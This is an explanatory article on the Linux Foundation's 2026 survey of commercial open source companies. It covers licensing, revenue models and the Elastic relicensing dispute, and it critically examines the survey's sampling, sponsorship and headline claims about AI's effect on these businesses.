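# The Linux Foundation's 2026 survey of commercial open source companies and what it shows about AI

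## How companies earn money from software they give away

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. A commercial open source software (COSS) company builds its main product around an open source project that it leads or largely maintains. Since the code is free to everyone, the company has to charge for something else. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, surveyed people who run such companies and published the results on 10 November 2026 as *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026*. To understand the results, readers need some knowledge of how the licences work and what these companies sell.

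### Licences

Copyright law forbids copying a program without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission and attaches conditions. The usual test of which conditions are acceptable is *The Open Source Definition* (2006), published by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves licences as open source. Access to the source code is only one of its ten criteria. A licence must also allow modified versions. It may not exclude any field of use, including business, or demand a royalty from someone who sells the software as part of a larger package. A competitor therefore has the same right to sell the code as the company that wrote it.

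Open source licences differ in the conditions they set. *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft*, a short primer from the Blue Oak Council, separates permissive licences from copyleft ones. A permissive licence, such as the Apache License 2.0, lets people do almost anything with the code, including putting it inside a closed commercial product. A copyleft licence gives the same freedom but, in certain circumstances, requires people who build new software on the code to release that software on open terms too. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux.

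The GPL requires a firm to share its source code only when it gives copies of the software to someone else. A firm can therefore change GPL code, run it on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet without sharing the source. *What Every User of Open Source Software Needs to Know* describes this as a loophole, which the stricter Affero GPL (AGPL) closes. A firm that modifies AGPL code and lets outsiders use it over a network has to offer them the modified source.

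With a source-available licence, anyone may read the code, but the owner withholds some of the rights in the Open Source Definition. The database company MongoDB wrote one, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone may use and modify SSPL software for free, but a firm that offers it to others as a service must publish its changes and the source of the management software it uses to run the service. Lawyers and advocates disagree about how to classify the SSPL. The Blue Oak Council lists it beside the AGPL, as a copyleft licence with a wide reach. MongoDB submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for approval but withdrew it once refusal looked certain. In January 2021, the Initiative's board published a statement, *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, rejecting the licence because it keeps cloud providers out of one field of use. The next day, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell replied in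 *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (Mitchell, 2021) that the board had botched the argument.

### Between the volunteer project and the closed vendor

In the early decades of free software, academics and hobbyists wrote the code, and any funding came from university or corporate research grants. Levine and Li (2019), in *Open Source*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, recall that nobody had a business model. Many projects still depend on volunteers, and their users get the program and whatever help other users choose to give, with no promise that a fault will be fixed by a set date. A closed-source vendor makes that kind of promise, but it sells permission to use the program and keeps the source code private, so a customer who wants a change has to ask for it and wait.

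A commercial open source company employs the engineers who do much of the work on a project and also accepts code from outsiders. Databricks, which sells a data platform, made ten times as many contributions to the open source engine Spark as any other company, by Levine and Li's count in 2019. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, employed hundreds of engineers in 2021. Elasticsearch also had 1,573 contributors, according to a comment by the programmer Drew DeVault reported by InfoQ (2021).

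Investors and researchers define commercial open source companies more loosely than the Open Source Initiative would. *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro, 2025), the previous edition of the Linux Foundation's study, included companies that release open weights (the trained numerical parameters of an AI model) and companies whose products have "a meaningful open source component alongside proprietary features". So a company can count as open source in such figures even if much of what it sells is closed.

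### What customers pay for

Paid support was the first revenue model to work. Around 1998, Red Hat, MySQL and others began selling support for software that anyone could download. Customers get the whole program free and pay for installation, maintenance or help when it breaks. Any consultancy whose engineers know the code can offer the same service for less, and so can a customer's own staff. Red Hat built a large business on support, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Levine and Li still advise founders against the model because a newcomer will probably end up competing with Red Hat.

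Under open core, the central product is open source and the company sells extra features under a closed licence. These are usually features that large organisations need and lone programmers do not, such as audit records or security controls. The company has to decide which features to close, and users who dislike its decisions can fork the project, which means copying the code and continuing it under another name. PlanetScale, a database company, made it a rule to keep open anything that would otherwise lock a customer in. A rival can also write its own versions of the paid features and give them away. Amazon did this to Elastic with a free distribution of Elasticsearch that, DevClass reported, came with enterprise security, alerting and machine learning under the Apache licence.

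Companies that sell hosting keep the code free and charge customers to run it for them. For a database, that includes handling backups, upgrades and night-time emergencies. Some newer companies build their business on hosting from the start. Notable Capital, a venture investor, says the database firms Neon and Supabase offer hosted services that are cheaper and better from the first day than running the code oneself, because each company spreads its costs over many customers. Few people therefore have reason to run the free code for serious work, and it serves mainly as marketing. Notable Capital invests in this market and has reason to favour this account, but it does explain why customers would pay for software they could download for free. Cloud providers are the obvious competitors, since they have more servers than any start-up.

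Dual licensing depends on copyleft. Wasserman's *The Evolution of Commercial Open Source Software* explains that MySQL offered identical code under two licences. Developers could build with the open source version for free, but they had to buy the commercial licence when they were ready to release a commercial product. The commercial licence exempted them from having to share their own source code. Unlike the paid version in an open core model, it added no features. Only the holder of the rights can grant this exemption, so a rival cannot sell it. However, a rival can offer a different database under a permissive licence, and a firm that only runs GPL code as a service may never need the exemption. Sun Microsystems paid $1 billion for MySQL in 2008, and Wasserman credits that sale with making the whole category attractive to investors.

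### From first download to signed contract

A company can use several of these models at once. For example, a hypothetical company called Tarnbase could give away its database as open source, sell a hosted version and charge large customers for closed features.

An engineer at a freight firm needs somewhere to store shipment records. She reads a post by one of Tarnbase's developer evangelists, who explain the project to programmers without selling anything, and has the database running on her laptop that afternoon. Nobody at Tarnbase knows she is using it. Three months later her prototype works, and she doesn't want to restart it at night herself, so she opens a hosted account with a company card at $80 a month. Two colleagues do the same. Tarnbase has won three paying accounts without a salesperson by letting people use the product first, which is called product-led growth.

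Tarnbase's usage records now show three accounts from one firm, all growing. In Levine and Li's description of the process, a sales representative at this point asks what organisation the users belong to and whether they are working on something that matters to it. In this case they are, because the freight firm is moving its whole tracking system. The engineer cannot sign for that, so the decision goes to the head of infrastructure, who wants audit records, a written guarantee of uptime and answers to a long security questionnaire. The purchasing department wants a discount. After five months of meetings the firm signs for $120,000 a year. Selling to large organisations through sales staff, contracts and procurement is called enterprise sales. The Linux Foundation's press release summarises the whole sequence as "Developers adopt, executives buy".

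Companies pursue large contracts, though they are slow to sell, because a few can bring in as much as hundreds of small accounts. Suppose Tarnbase has 10,000 active users and 5% of them open a paid account, a rate that Levine and Li use as an illustration. Those 500 accounts, at $80 a month each, bring in $480,000 a year, the same amount as four contracts like the freight firm's. The contracts require salespeople and lawyers, which the small accounts paid by card do not, and Tarnbase would not have known which companies to call without the free downloads.

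Levine and Li warn that a free product can be so good that users see no reason to pay. Download counts can also be misleading. At XenSource, the open source company that Levine once ran, the total for a time included many downloads that never finished.

### Resale by cloud providers, and relicensing

Now suppose that a large cloud provider adds Tarnbase's database to the services it sells. The provider needs no permission and pays no royalty. The freight firm may already rent its servers from that provider, and *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (Lwin, 2025) describes such a purchase as taking only a few clicks and some money. The provider has to pay for machines and operators, but it can leave most of the development to Tarnbase.

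People already disagreed in 2019 about how much harm this does. Levine and Li thought founders worried too much, and knew of no open source company that a cloud provider had fully displaced. They argued that customers dislike depending on a single vendor and prefer to buy from the people who wrote the code. But a company can avoid being fully displaced and still lose a good part of its hosting income to a reseller, which was roughly Elastic's complaint about Amazon.

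Companies usually respond by relicensing, which means changing the licence of later versions of a project. On 14 January 2021 Elastic announced that, from version 7.11, it would replace the Apache licence for Elasticsearch and its companion program Kibana with a choice between the SSPL and Elastic's own source-available licence. In *Doubling down on open, Part II*, Elastic said it wanted to restrict cloud providers from selling the software as a service "without contributing back". It expected most users not to notice the change, since more than 90% of new downloads were already of a version under its own licence.

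Many of the contributors had never worked for Elastic, and DeVault objected that they still owned the copyright in their code. But he acknowledged that they had licensed Elastic to distribute it without restriction, so they had little basis for an objection. The Open Source Initiative accepted that a company may need a different licence as its business changes, but it was angry that Elastic kept using the word "open", and that people who had given their time to a common resource now found their work in a proprietary product. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist whom InfoQ also quoted, concluded that anyone who relied on Elastic's assurances was a fool.

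Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded within about a week with *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, which announced a fork under the Apache licence for both the public and Amazon's own services. The fork, OpenSearch, followed in April 2021. It was based on Elasticsearch 7.10.2, which Elastic had released under the old terms and could not withdraw. Other companies joined, including Logz.io, whose chief executive promised in AWS's launch post to work on the project. Amazon also agreed to remove the name Elasticsearch from its service, which Elastic welcomed.

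*Elasticsearch is open source, again* (Willison, 2024), dated 29 August 2024, reports Elastic's announcement that it would add the AGPL as a third licence option in the coming weeks, which would make the software open source again. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote for the company that the 2021 licence change had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was now fully invested in its fork and customers had mostly stopped confusing the two products. Amanda Brock, who heads the open source organisation OpenUK, told ITPro that the return was great news. Banon gave no sales figures, and the success he described is narrower than Elastic's aim in 2021. Amazon still sells search as a service, but it lost the name and the free supply of new code from Elastic's engineers, so it had to pay for engineers of its own.

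That last cost protects a company like Elastic only while code is expensive to write, and the same is true of the closed features in an open core product. The Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026) asked companies about their business models, licensing and defences against rivals. Its stated purpose was to find out how they "successfully capture economic value at scale". By the time the results came out in November, the foundation was asking what these companies' customers are paying for if AI can write the code for almost nothing.

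## Who ran the 2026 survey, who answered and what the sample can support

Linux Foundation Research, the Linux Foundation's research department, ran the study with Serena, a venture capital firm in Paris. People in the industry filled in 225 questionnaires in the spring of 2026. The listed authors are Sam Boysel of the Linux Foundation, Anni Lai of the LF AI & Data Foundation and Matthieu Lavergne of Serena. Boysel and Lavergne also worked on the 2025 edition. AWS, Red Hat, Futurewei, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and LF AI & Data sponsored the 2026 study. CNCF looks after open source projects for running software in the cloud, and LF AI & Data does the same for AI and data projects. Both belong to the Linux Foundation.

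### What the authors and sponsors stand to gain

The Linux Foundation promotes open source and draws income from corporate members and sponsors, so it has an interest in making open source look like good business. Everyone else involved shares that interest, for their own reasons. This is a reason to check the survey's methods, but not evidence that anyone distorted the results.

Serena's *Investment team* lists AI and open source among Lavergne's fields at the firm. The Org's *Matthieu Lavergne*, a directory profile, lists board seats at Kotzilla, switstack and OpsMill. A fund that owns shares in open source companies gains when other investors think well of them. It would also lose money if it believed a flattering survey and invested on that basis, so Serena has some use for accurate figures too.

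AWS can resell other companies' software without paying them only while the licences stay open, so it has an interest in a finding that companies respond to AI by opening more of their code. The Linux Foundation's catalogue of studies includes an earlier survey that AWS commissioned on what people knew and thought of OpenSearch, its fork of Elasticsearch. Red Hat's support business depends on customers trusting the vendor.

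One of the three authors, Lai, works for a sponsor, Futurewei, which is the American research company of the Chinese group Huawei. The study's page gives her affiliation as LF AI & Data, where she is a board member, but LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff* also lists her as Futurewei's head of open source operations and marketing.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) has accused Futurewei of using its work with the Linux Foundation to help Huawei. In a September 2025 letter, the committee pointed to a 2023 report, sponsored by Futurewei, that urged the open source community to help break Apple and Google's hold on mobile phones. It also alleged that Futurewei helped launch a Linux Foundation project in 2024 to win acceptance for Huawei's phone system. These accusations concern a market in which Huawei competes directly, whereas Futurewei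 has no such obvious stake in whether AI helps open source start-ups.

The Linux Foundation's *LF Research 2027 Prospectus* gives an idea of how much say a sponsor can have in a shared study. The cheapest sponsorship costs $5,000 and lets a sponsor review the questionnaire before it goes out, see the findings early and get its own link to the survey. A $15,000 sponsor also gets a short testimonial in the report and a quote in the publicity. The single title sponsor pays $50,000 and writes the foreword. Stormy Peters of AWS wrote the foreword to the 2026 report, which would fit a title sponsorship, though the foundation may have used other terms that year.

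The prospectus lists points for clients who commission their own study to settle in advance, including the hypothesis to test, "or headlines desired from research". That wording is unfortunate for a department that promises independent facts, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered a headline for this survey. Review by people at AWS or Red Hat can also improve a questionnaire, since they know the industry and may spot a question that founders would misread. The risk is that they might ask the researchers to leave out a question, and readers couldn't detect the omission from the published dataset.

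### The questionnaire

The Linux Foundation told respondents that the survey would take about 15 minutes. They could answer in English, simplified Chinese or Japanese. The questions covered strategy and the difficulties of building a business around an open source project. Anyone who finished got a discount code for one of the foundation's online courses or certification exams, valid for registrations before 30 September 2026. Each complete response also supported a fund that pays for developers to travel to events.

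The foundation asked leaders of companies with several commercial open source projects to answer for the one they considered most important. The answers on licensing therefore describe only those projects, and a company that keeps its main project open while closing two smaller ones would count as open.

Neither the introduction nor the notices in the foundation's April and May newsletters mention AI. This counts in the survey's favour, because people with strong feelings about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. An invitation to a survey about AI would have drawn enthusiasts and people with a grievance.

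The survey's introduction does not name any sponsors either. The Linux Foundation thanked three sponsors and four distribution partners by name in the introduction to a similar survey on open source programme offices, the teams that manage open source inside large organisations. Founders would not have learned from the first page of the commercial open source survey that AWS was paying for part of it, so they had less reason to hold back complaints about cloud providers.

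Respondents weren't asked for their names or for anything that could identify their companies. This makes it easier for the head of a start-up to admit that AI is taking customers away, without worrying that an investor will find the answer. But it also means that outsiders can't verify the answers, for instance against a company's accounts, or find out how many different companies took part. They can recalculate the percentages, because the foundation has published the dataset on Zenodo, an open archive for research data.

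### Dates and recruitment

The earliest dated invitation, published in Japanese in the Linux Foundation's *Articles about Open source jp* (2026), is from 27 March 2026. On 15 April, the Linux Foundation (2026) invited readers of its English newsletter to take part, and on 13 May it told them this was their last chance. The survey was therefore open for at least 47 days. The results came out in November, when the answers were about six months old, so respondents were judging the AI tools available in spring.

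The invitations in both newsletters were open to anyone. The foundation said it wanted to hear from founders and enterprise leaders, but it opened its April notice with a broader question: "Do you have experience commercializing open source?" In May it asked whether readers were "involved with the commercialization of open source". A product manager at a bank's software supplier or a lawyer who drafts licences could truthfully say yes, so any screening had to happen in the questionnaire.

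The foundation describes the 225 people in the results as "founders and enterprise leaders". Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) quotes at length from the press release, in which Lavergne refers to "the 225 founders we surveyed" and CNCF's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, also mentions only founders. This loose wording matters a little because a founder usually knows whether the whole company is doing better because of AI, while someone who leads one part of a large firm may only know about that part.

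Nobody can calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation. The foundation's prospectus lists more than a million email addresses, 593,000 followers on X and 423,000 on LinkedIn, though only about 5,000 people subscribe to the research department's own emails. Few of the people on these channels run a commercial open source company.

The prospectus also describes distribution partners, organisations that send a survey to their own communities with a target of 100 completed responses. If the 2026 survey had such a partner and it hit the target, 44% of the sample would have come from one community. A sponsor with its own survey link could have a similar effect.

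### Who the respondents were

The published results group respondents by company size and funding. Some work for companies with less than $5 million in annual recurring revenue (the subscription income a company can expect each year) and others for companies with more than $20 million, so the sample is not limited to start-ups that have barely begun to sell.

Three of the percentages that Slashdot quotes also make it possible to estimate how many respondents had venture capital behind them. Open core is a revenue model for 53% of the venture-backed companies, 38% of the others and 43% of the whole sample. If v is the share with venture backing, then

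53v + 38(1 − v) = 43

which gives v = 5/15, or one third. That would be about 75 of the 225. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 40%, and the calculation assumes that nearly everyone answered both questions. Even so, most respondents seem to work for companies without venture capital. They could be self-funded firms of two people or something much larger.

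This makes the sample broader than one drawn from an investor's records, but it also makes it hard to say which population the sample should resemble. Pollsters with too many pensioners in a sample can give each pensioner's answer less weight, because they know from a census how many pensioners there are. No census of commercial open source companies exists. The closest substitute is the set of more than 800 venture-backed companies that the foundation and Serena used for the 2025 edition, and most of the 2026 respondents appear to come from outside it.

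### The margins a random sample would have

If all 225 respondents answered the question about AI, 72% would be 162 people. The press release reports 8% negative answers, which would be 18 people. The remaining 45 would have given some other answer.

Suppose for a moment that the researchers had a complete list of these companies and picked 225 at random. They would still have had some luck, good or bad, in whom they picked. The usual measure of that luck is the 95% margin of error:

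1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share that gave an answer and n is the number of people. If researchers drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would land within this distance of the true figure. For p = 0.72 and n = 225, the margin is 5.9 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 66% and 78%. The 57% who named brand recognition and trust as their main advantage would have a margin of 6.5 points.

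Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In a subgroup of 50 people, a figure of 72% would have a margin of about 12 points. The gap in open core between venture-backed companies and the rest is 15 points, but with about 75 companies in one group and 150 in the other, the margin on that difference is nearly 14 points. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the real gap could be as small as one or two points.

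### Why an open invitation does not earn those margins

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and this survey's respondents were not chosen at random. They saw an invitation and decided to spend 15 minutes on the survey. If that decision was unrelated to how AI had affected their companies, the results might be close to those of a random sample. Otherwise, they are off by an amount that the margin of error doesn't include.

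Suppose AI has helped 560 of 1,000 commercial open source companies. Their leaders are in a good mood, and 29% of them answer the survey, compared with 14.5% of leaders at the other 440. The survey then collects about 162 positive answers and 64 others, so the researchers report that AI has helped 72% of companies when the true figure is 56%. That 16-point error is well outside the survey's 5.9-point margin of error.

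Self-selection could also make the reported figure too low. If leaders whom AI had not helped were twice as likely to answer as those it had, a reported 72% would correspond to a true figure of about 84%. Collecting 22,500 answers would shrink the margin of error to 0.6 points but would not reduce the error from self-selection.

The direction of any bias in the 2026 sample is a matter of judgement. The invitations did not mention AI, which removes the most direct source of bias, but indirect sources remain. Founders who are laying off staff may not have the patience for a questionnaire, and a course discount is worth more to companies that are hiring and training people. Both effects would tilt the sample toward growing companies. However, large and successful companies get many surveys and ignore most of them, which would leave them underrepresented.

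The foundation's ties to the industry may also have affected who responded. It now hosts OpenSearch, the fork that competes with Elastic. Companies that closed their licences and then faced a competing fork hosted by the foundation have less reason to read its newsletter or answer its survey. If they are missing from the sample, the survey would understate how often companies close their code. The answers about trust may be skewed too, because people who follow an open source nonprofit probably care more than most about what a community thinks of a company.

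Aniszczyk said in the press release that the findings "prove that AI isn't a threat to commercial open source software". A self-selected sample of 225 can't prove that, and 18 of the respondents apparently thought AI had done their companies more harm than good. But the sample supports the direction of the result much better than its size. Positive answers outnumber negative ones nine to one, so for the two to be equally common among all companies, leaders whom AI had helped would have to be nine times as likely to respond as leaders it had hurt. A gap that large is hard to believe among people who are still running companies.

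### Companies that no longer exist

The last condition matters because a company that has closed has no leader to fill in a questionnaire. The error that arises when failures are missing from the data is called survivorship bias. Unlike self-selection, it would remain even if every existing company answered.

Suppose AI had damaged 50 companies so badly that they shut down before March 2026. If their leaders had been able to answer, the sample would have had 275 people in it. The 162 positive answers would have been 59% of the total, and negative answers would have risen from 18 (8%) to 68 (25%). It would take 99 such companies to bring the positive share down to half.

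The figure of 50 is an illustration. Nobody has counted the real number, which may be far lower. Some companies that ran out of money for reasons unrelated to AI may have been getting real help from it until the end. Still, the percentage is sensitive to missing companies. In this example, 50 of them move it by 13 points, more than twice the margin of error for a random sample.

A few former founders may have responded, since the April invitation was open to anyone with experience of commercialising open source. But the questions ask about "your COSS company" in the present tense, which would have been hard to answer for someone whose company had closed. Companies can also leave the population without failing. A company bought by a larger firm may no longer have a leader who speaks for it, and one that has moved its product to a closed licence may no longer consider itself an open source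 company. If AI was the reason for the licence change, the survey has lost a case needed to assess AI's effects.

### Respondents, companies and earlier years

In the survey, 72% of respondents reported a net positive impact from AI. The Linux Foundation describes the figure correctly lower down in its press release, but in the headline it refers to 72% of commercial open source companies. The survey was anonymous, so a chief executive and a head of engineering at the same company could both have answered and been counted separately.

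Multiple responses from the same company are probably a small problem. Even if 20 companies sent in two responses each, and all 40 reported a benefit from AI, the share would change little. The 225 respondents would represent 205 companies, and 142 of those, or 69%, would have reported a benefit, compared with 72% of respondents.

The survey also has no earlier year to compare with. The foundation calls it the "second annual study of 225 founders and enterprise leaders", but the 2025 edition did not survey anyone. For that edition, Boysel and colleagues used financial records of venture-backed companies from 2000 to 2024, which the Linux Foundation says they combined with nearly three years of data on the companies' public code repositories on GitHub, the site where most open source projects keep their code. We therefore can't tell whether the 72% is a rise or a fall from the year before.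 A 2027 edition could provide the first comparison if the foundation asks the same question again.

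## What the survey found about AI, trust and revenue

In the survey, 72% of respondents called AI's net effect on their companies positive, 8% called it negative, and 20% gave neither answer. Some of that 20% may have noticed no effect, and others may have found good and bad effects that roughly cancelled out. It would be useful to know how many are in each group, because AI could still help or hurt the companies it has barely affected so far.

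Respondents had to weigh AI's benefits and harms themselves to judge whether its net effect was positive. A founder whose engineers save one afternoon a week gives the same answer as a founder whose sales have doubled. A company that has lost a tenth of its customers to AI can also answer "positive" if it has cut its costs by more than the revenue it lost. The 72% is therefore the share of companies whose leaders judged that AI had helped more than it hurt, by any amount.

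### Where the benefits appeared

Respondents most often named internal productivity as a benefit of AI (73%), followed by market expansion (46%) and new ways to make money (39%), according to the press release excerpts on Slashdot. These shares add up to 158%, so respondents could name more than one benefit.

The number of respondents these shares represent depends on who was asked the question. If all 225 were asked, about 164 saw a gain in productivity and just over 100 saw their market expand. If only the 162 who called AI a net positive were asked, the numbers fall to about 118 and 75, or 53% and 33% of the whole sample.

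The Linux Foundation concludes that the gains so far are mostly inside companies. That is a fair summary of the ranking, but the second-placed answer, a larger market, deserves more attention than it got. Faster engineering lowers a company's costs or improves its product, but its rivals can buy the same AI tools. A larger market means more people who might pay. Even on the stricter reading, a third of the sample thought AI had expanded their market.

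Some of this demand may be for AI products that the respondents sell. The 2025 edition of the study counted companies that release open-weight AI models. The foundation's summary of the 2026 results does not exclude such companies from the 72% or give a separate figure for them. Companies that make tools for running AI models would be likely to say that AI has helped their business, because AI use creates demand for their products.

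A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of the respondents work for companies that sell AI products, and 95% of those report a positive impact. They would account for 28.5 of the 72 percentage points. The other 70% of respondents would account for the remaining 43.5 points, which means 62% of them (43.5/70) would report a positive impact. That is still a clear majority, but it is ten points below the headline figure and more useful to someone running a database company. A split by company size or age would also help, because a five-person start-up founded last year has probably built its way of working around AI, while an older company has had to change its habits.

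The survey's finding on jobs is less positive than the rest, with AI roles the only hiring category growing on net. Presumably, more companies were adding AI staff than cutting them, while in every other category at least as many were cutting staff as adding them. This could be because companies are getting more work out of the same engineers or because they have stopped growing. Aniszczyk called AI "an accelerating tailwind" for commercial open source, but if these companies are expanding, they are mostly doing so without adding people.

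Lavergne says most founders in the survey see AI as a productivity gain for now, but he expects bigger benefits later. He predicts in the press release that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will become the largest users of open source and will choose software that is open, proven and trusted. He is an investor in the market he is forecasting.

A separate 2026 study of software security by the Open Source Security Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, provides some evidence for the first half of his prediction. In it, 60% of teams said AI coding assistants had increased the number of external packages in their code. Packages are ready-made pieces of software, many of them open source, so AI does seem to increase the use of open source. However, 58% of the teams were also shipping code faster than security reviews could keep up, so they may not have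 been choosing packages with much care. A company also earns nothing from a package that an agent installs unless somebody later has a reason to pay.

### Opening and closing the core product

AI did not lead most companies to change their strategy. Among those that adapted, nearly twice as many opened more of their core product as closed it. The Linux Foundation put this ratio in the summary at the top of its press release and mentioned the lack of change only further down. It rounded "nearly twice" up to "twice as often" on the report's download page.

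Neither summary gives the number of companies behind the ratio, which matters a great deal. The three rows below use invented counts, each of which would justify the phrase "nearly twice as many". The margins are calculated as if the survey had used a random sample, which it did not.

| Companies that opened more | Companies that closed more | Share of all 225 that did either | Share of these that opened | Margin of error |
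|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 10% | 65% | ±19 points |
| 40 | 21 | 27% | 66% | ±12 points |
| 70 | 37 | 48% | 65% | ±9 points |

If 15 companies opened and 8 closed, the true share that opened could be as low as 46%, which would make closing slightly more common. If 40 opened and 21 closed, opening would almost certainly be ahead, though its lead could be anywhere from narrow to more than three to one. The last row is close to the largest count consistent with a strategy "mostly unchanged by AI".

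The middle row also shows how the choice of statistic affects the impression readers get. In that example, 18% of the companies opened more of their product, 9% closed more and 73% did neither. An equally accurate headline would be that nearly three quarters of companies had neither opened nor closed more of their core product in response to AI.

Counting companies also doesn't show how large each change was. A company counts as having opened its product whether it moved one small paid feature into its free version or released everything. Likewise, one company may have closed a minor tool while another took its whole database out of open source.

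Still, the lead of nearly two to one for opening is more impressive than it first appears, because some companies in the sample had nothing left to open. Open core companies have closed features they could release, and some hosting companies have private management software, but a company whose code is already fully open can only stay as it is or close something. If the counts turn out to be large, the lead would be a real sign of how these companies see their interests.

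Aniszczyk made the stronger claim that the ecosystem was "leaning further into collaboration". A count of licence decisions doesn't measure collaboration, because a company can put a feature under an open licence and still refuse every outside contribution.

### Whether trust really beats code

The press release's title also includes the claim "Brand and Trust, Not Code, Ranks as Top Competitive Advantage". This claim is based on a question about what sets the companies apart. About 128 people, or 57%, named brand recognition and trust. Far fewer people named enterprise features, integrations with other products or community size.

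The title's claim that 57% consider brand and trust their top advantage is correct if each person could choose only one answer. If people could choose several, 57% is the share who included it among their answers. For example, if 128 people chose it but only 50 of them would have ranked it first, it would be the top advantage for 22% of the sample, even though it was the most common answer.

It is unclear from the foundation's summary whether this question allowed one answer or several, but the foundation has used the word "top" for questions with several answers before. *The State of Global Open Source 2025* (Gerosa and Lawson, 2025) reports on a Linux Foundation survey that asked people whose organisations use open source for their "top expectations from a support provider" and let them select up to three.

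The top answer, "brand recognition and trust," which 57% named, also combines two different things. People can have heard of a company without being willing to rely on it. Elastic was as well known as ever in 2021, when Quinn was calling its users fools for believing its assurances. A founder therefore can't tell from the 57% figure whether to spend money on advertising or on keeping promises to users.

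In the press release, Aniszczyk describes the same finding as "brand recognition and community trust". On its download page, the Linux Foundation recommends prioritizing community trust and recognition. The word "community" narrows the meaning, because a bank's purchasing department can trust a vendor without knowing that a community exists. The Foundation's recommendation also rests on the assumption that trust came before success. Successful companies have more customers who know their name, so their leaders would be more likely to cite brand as an advantage, whatever had caused the success.

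The words "not code" are the weakest part of the title. Two of the three runners-up in the press release, enterprise features and integrations, are code, although none of the three is "code" as such. Someone who believed that customers paid for a better program could have chosen either one, so the votes for software are split between at least two answers, while brand and trust share one.

For example, suppose that people could choose several answers, and that 35% chose enterprise features, 32% chose integrations and 7% chose both. Then 60% would have named some kind of software as an advantage, three points more than named brand and trust. The press release's claim that brand and trust were well ahead of each alternative would still be true. The survey supports the narrower claim that no other single answer was as popular. That is interesting because many founders are engineers, and one might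 have expected them to put their product first.

### Revenue models

Support and services are the most common source of revenue, at 63% of companies. Managed cloud, or hosting, follows at 49%, and open core is at 43%. About 146 of the 225 companies (65%) use two or more revenue models.

Paid support ranked first, although Levine and Li warned founders against relying on it in 2019. They were writing for a venture capital firm, and most of the survey's respondents probably work for companies without venture capital. Support income tends to grow only as fast as a company can hire people to provide it. That is a serious drawback for an investor who wants a company to grow a hundredfold, but much less of one for two engineers who want to make a living from their project.

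The percentages show how many companies earn money from each source, not how much they earn from it. A company that gets 2% of its income from support counts toward the 63% just as much as one that gets 98%. These figures therefore don't show whether support or hosting brings in more revenue across the industry.

Managed cloud is much more common among larger companies, offered by 66% of those with more than $20 million in annual recurring revenue and 35% of those with less than $5 million. This 31-point gap would exceed the margin of error even if the groups were small. With 80 companies in the lower band and 50 in the upper one (again invented numbers), the margin would be about 17 points.

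The press release explains the gap by saying that companies add models as they grow and don't switch from one to another. That may well be true, but the survey compared small companies with different, larger ones at a single point in time. Companies may add hosting once they are big enough to run it, or those that offered it from the start, as Neon and Supabase did, may have grown faster because of it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to survey the same companies again in a few years, which is difficult when the survey is anonymous.

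According to the press release, companies turn trust into revenue through these models. Respondents said that they had trust and how they earned money, but the connection between the two is the foundation's interpretation. A direct test would compare the revenue of companies that named trust with that of similar companies that didn't.

### From user to customer

Four out of five companies convert users into customers within 12 months, according to the Linux Foundation. The figure describes how long conversion takes when it happens, not what share of users convert. If 5% of Tarnbase's users open a paid account, typically after three months, Tarnbase is one of the four in five. The other 95% of its users don't affect the figure because they have no conversion time.

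Companies may also underestimate how long users take to convert, because many can't see when those users started. If Tarnbase counts from the day the freight firm's engineer opened her hosted account, it misses her three months on the free version, and she seems to have converted on her first day. The end point is uncertain too, because it could be her first card payment or the large contract, which came at least five months later.

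Larger companies add enterprise sales to product-led growth, and 47% of respondents (about 106 people) named building an enterprise sales capability as a challenge in scaling up. The Linux Foundation calls this the top challenge. As with the trust question, it is unclear whether respondents ranked it first most often or only mentioned it most often.

In either case, the answer is hard to reconcile with the finding on jobs. If sales was one of the hiring categories, companies on the whole were not adding the people they said they needed. They may not be able to afford experienced salespeople, or may have trouble finding any who can talk to engineers. Some may hope AI will do part of the selling.

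Nearly half of these companies are struggling to build an enterprise sales operation, which suggests that a trusted name is not enough to win large contracts. Developers who trust a product bring it into their organisation, but the company then has to persuade people who have never used it.

### What buyers look for

Founders can only guess at their customers' reasons. Two surveys of people who use open source at work provide a partial check on those guesses, although neither is limited to customers of commercial open source companies.

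Perforce (2026) conducted the first of these surveys with the Open Source Initiative and the Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. OpenLogic's *2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) reports 712 responses, collected between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenLogic is the part of Perforce that sells support for open source software, so Perforce gains if readers conclude they need help. The respondents ranged from engineers to top executives, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026).

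When asked why they adopt open source, 62% of respondents cited saving on licence fees and 55% cited avoiding lock-in, which means depending on a vendor so heavily that leaving becomes too expensive. The survey's organisers emphasised lock-in. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part* has a section headed "Control has replaced cost", although cost was seven points ahead.

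Perforce reports that the share of respondents who gave the lock-in answer rose by 68% in a year, which means it went from roughly 33% to 55%. Some of that rise may reflect a change in who took part, because this time OpenLogic merged the survey with a formerly separate one for users of the programming language PHP. The answer was more common in the EU and the UK (63%) than in North America (51%). Matthew Weier O'Phinney, the report's lead author, links the difference to stricter European rules and a wish to keep control of data.

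These buyers seem to contradict the founders, but the two surveys asked about different decisions. Perforce asked why people use open source, while the Linux Foundation asked founders what sets their company apart from others. An open source licence lets buyers who worry about lock-in keep using the code if the vendor raises its prices or goes bankrupt, so they need to trust the company less. But a firm might choose an open source database because it is free and easy to leave, and then pay the best-known company to run it.

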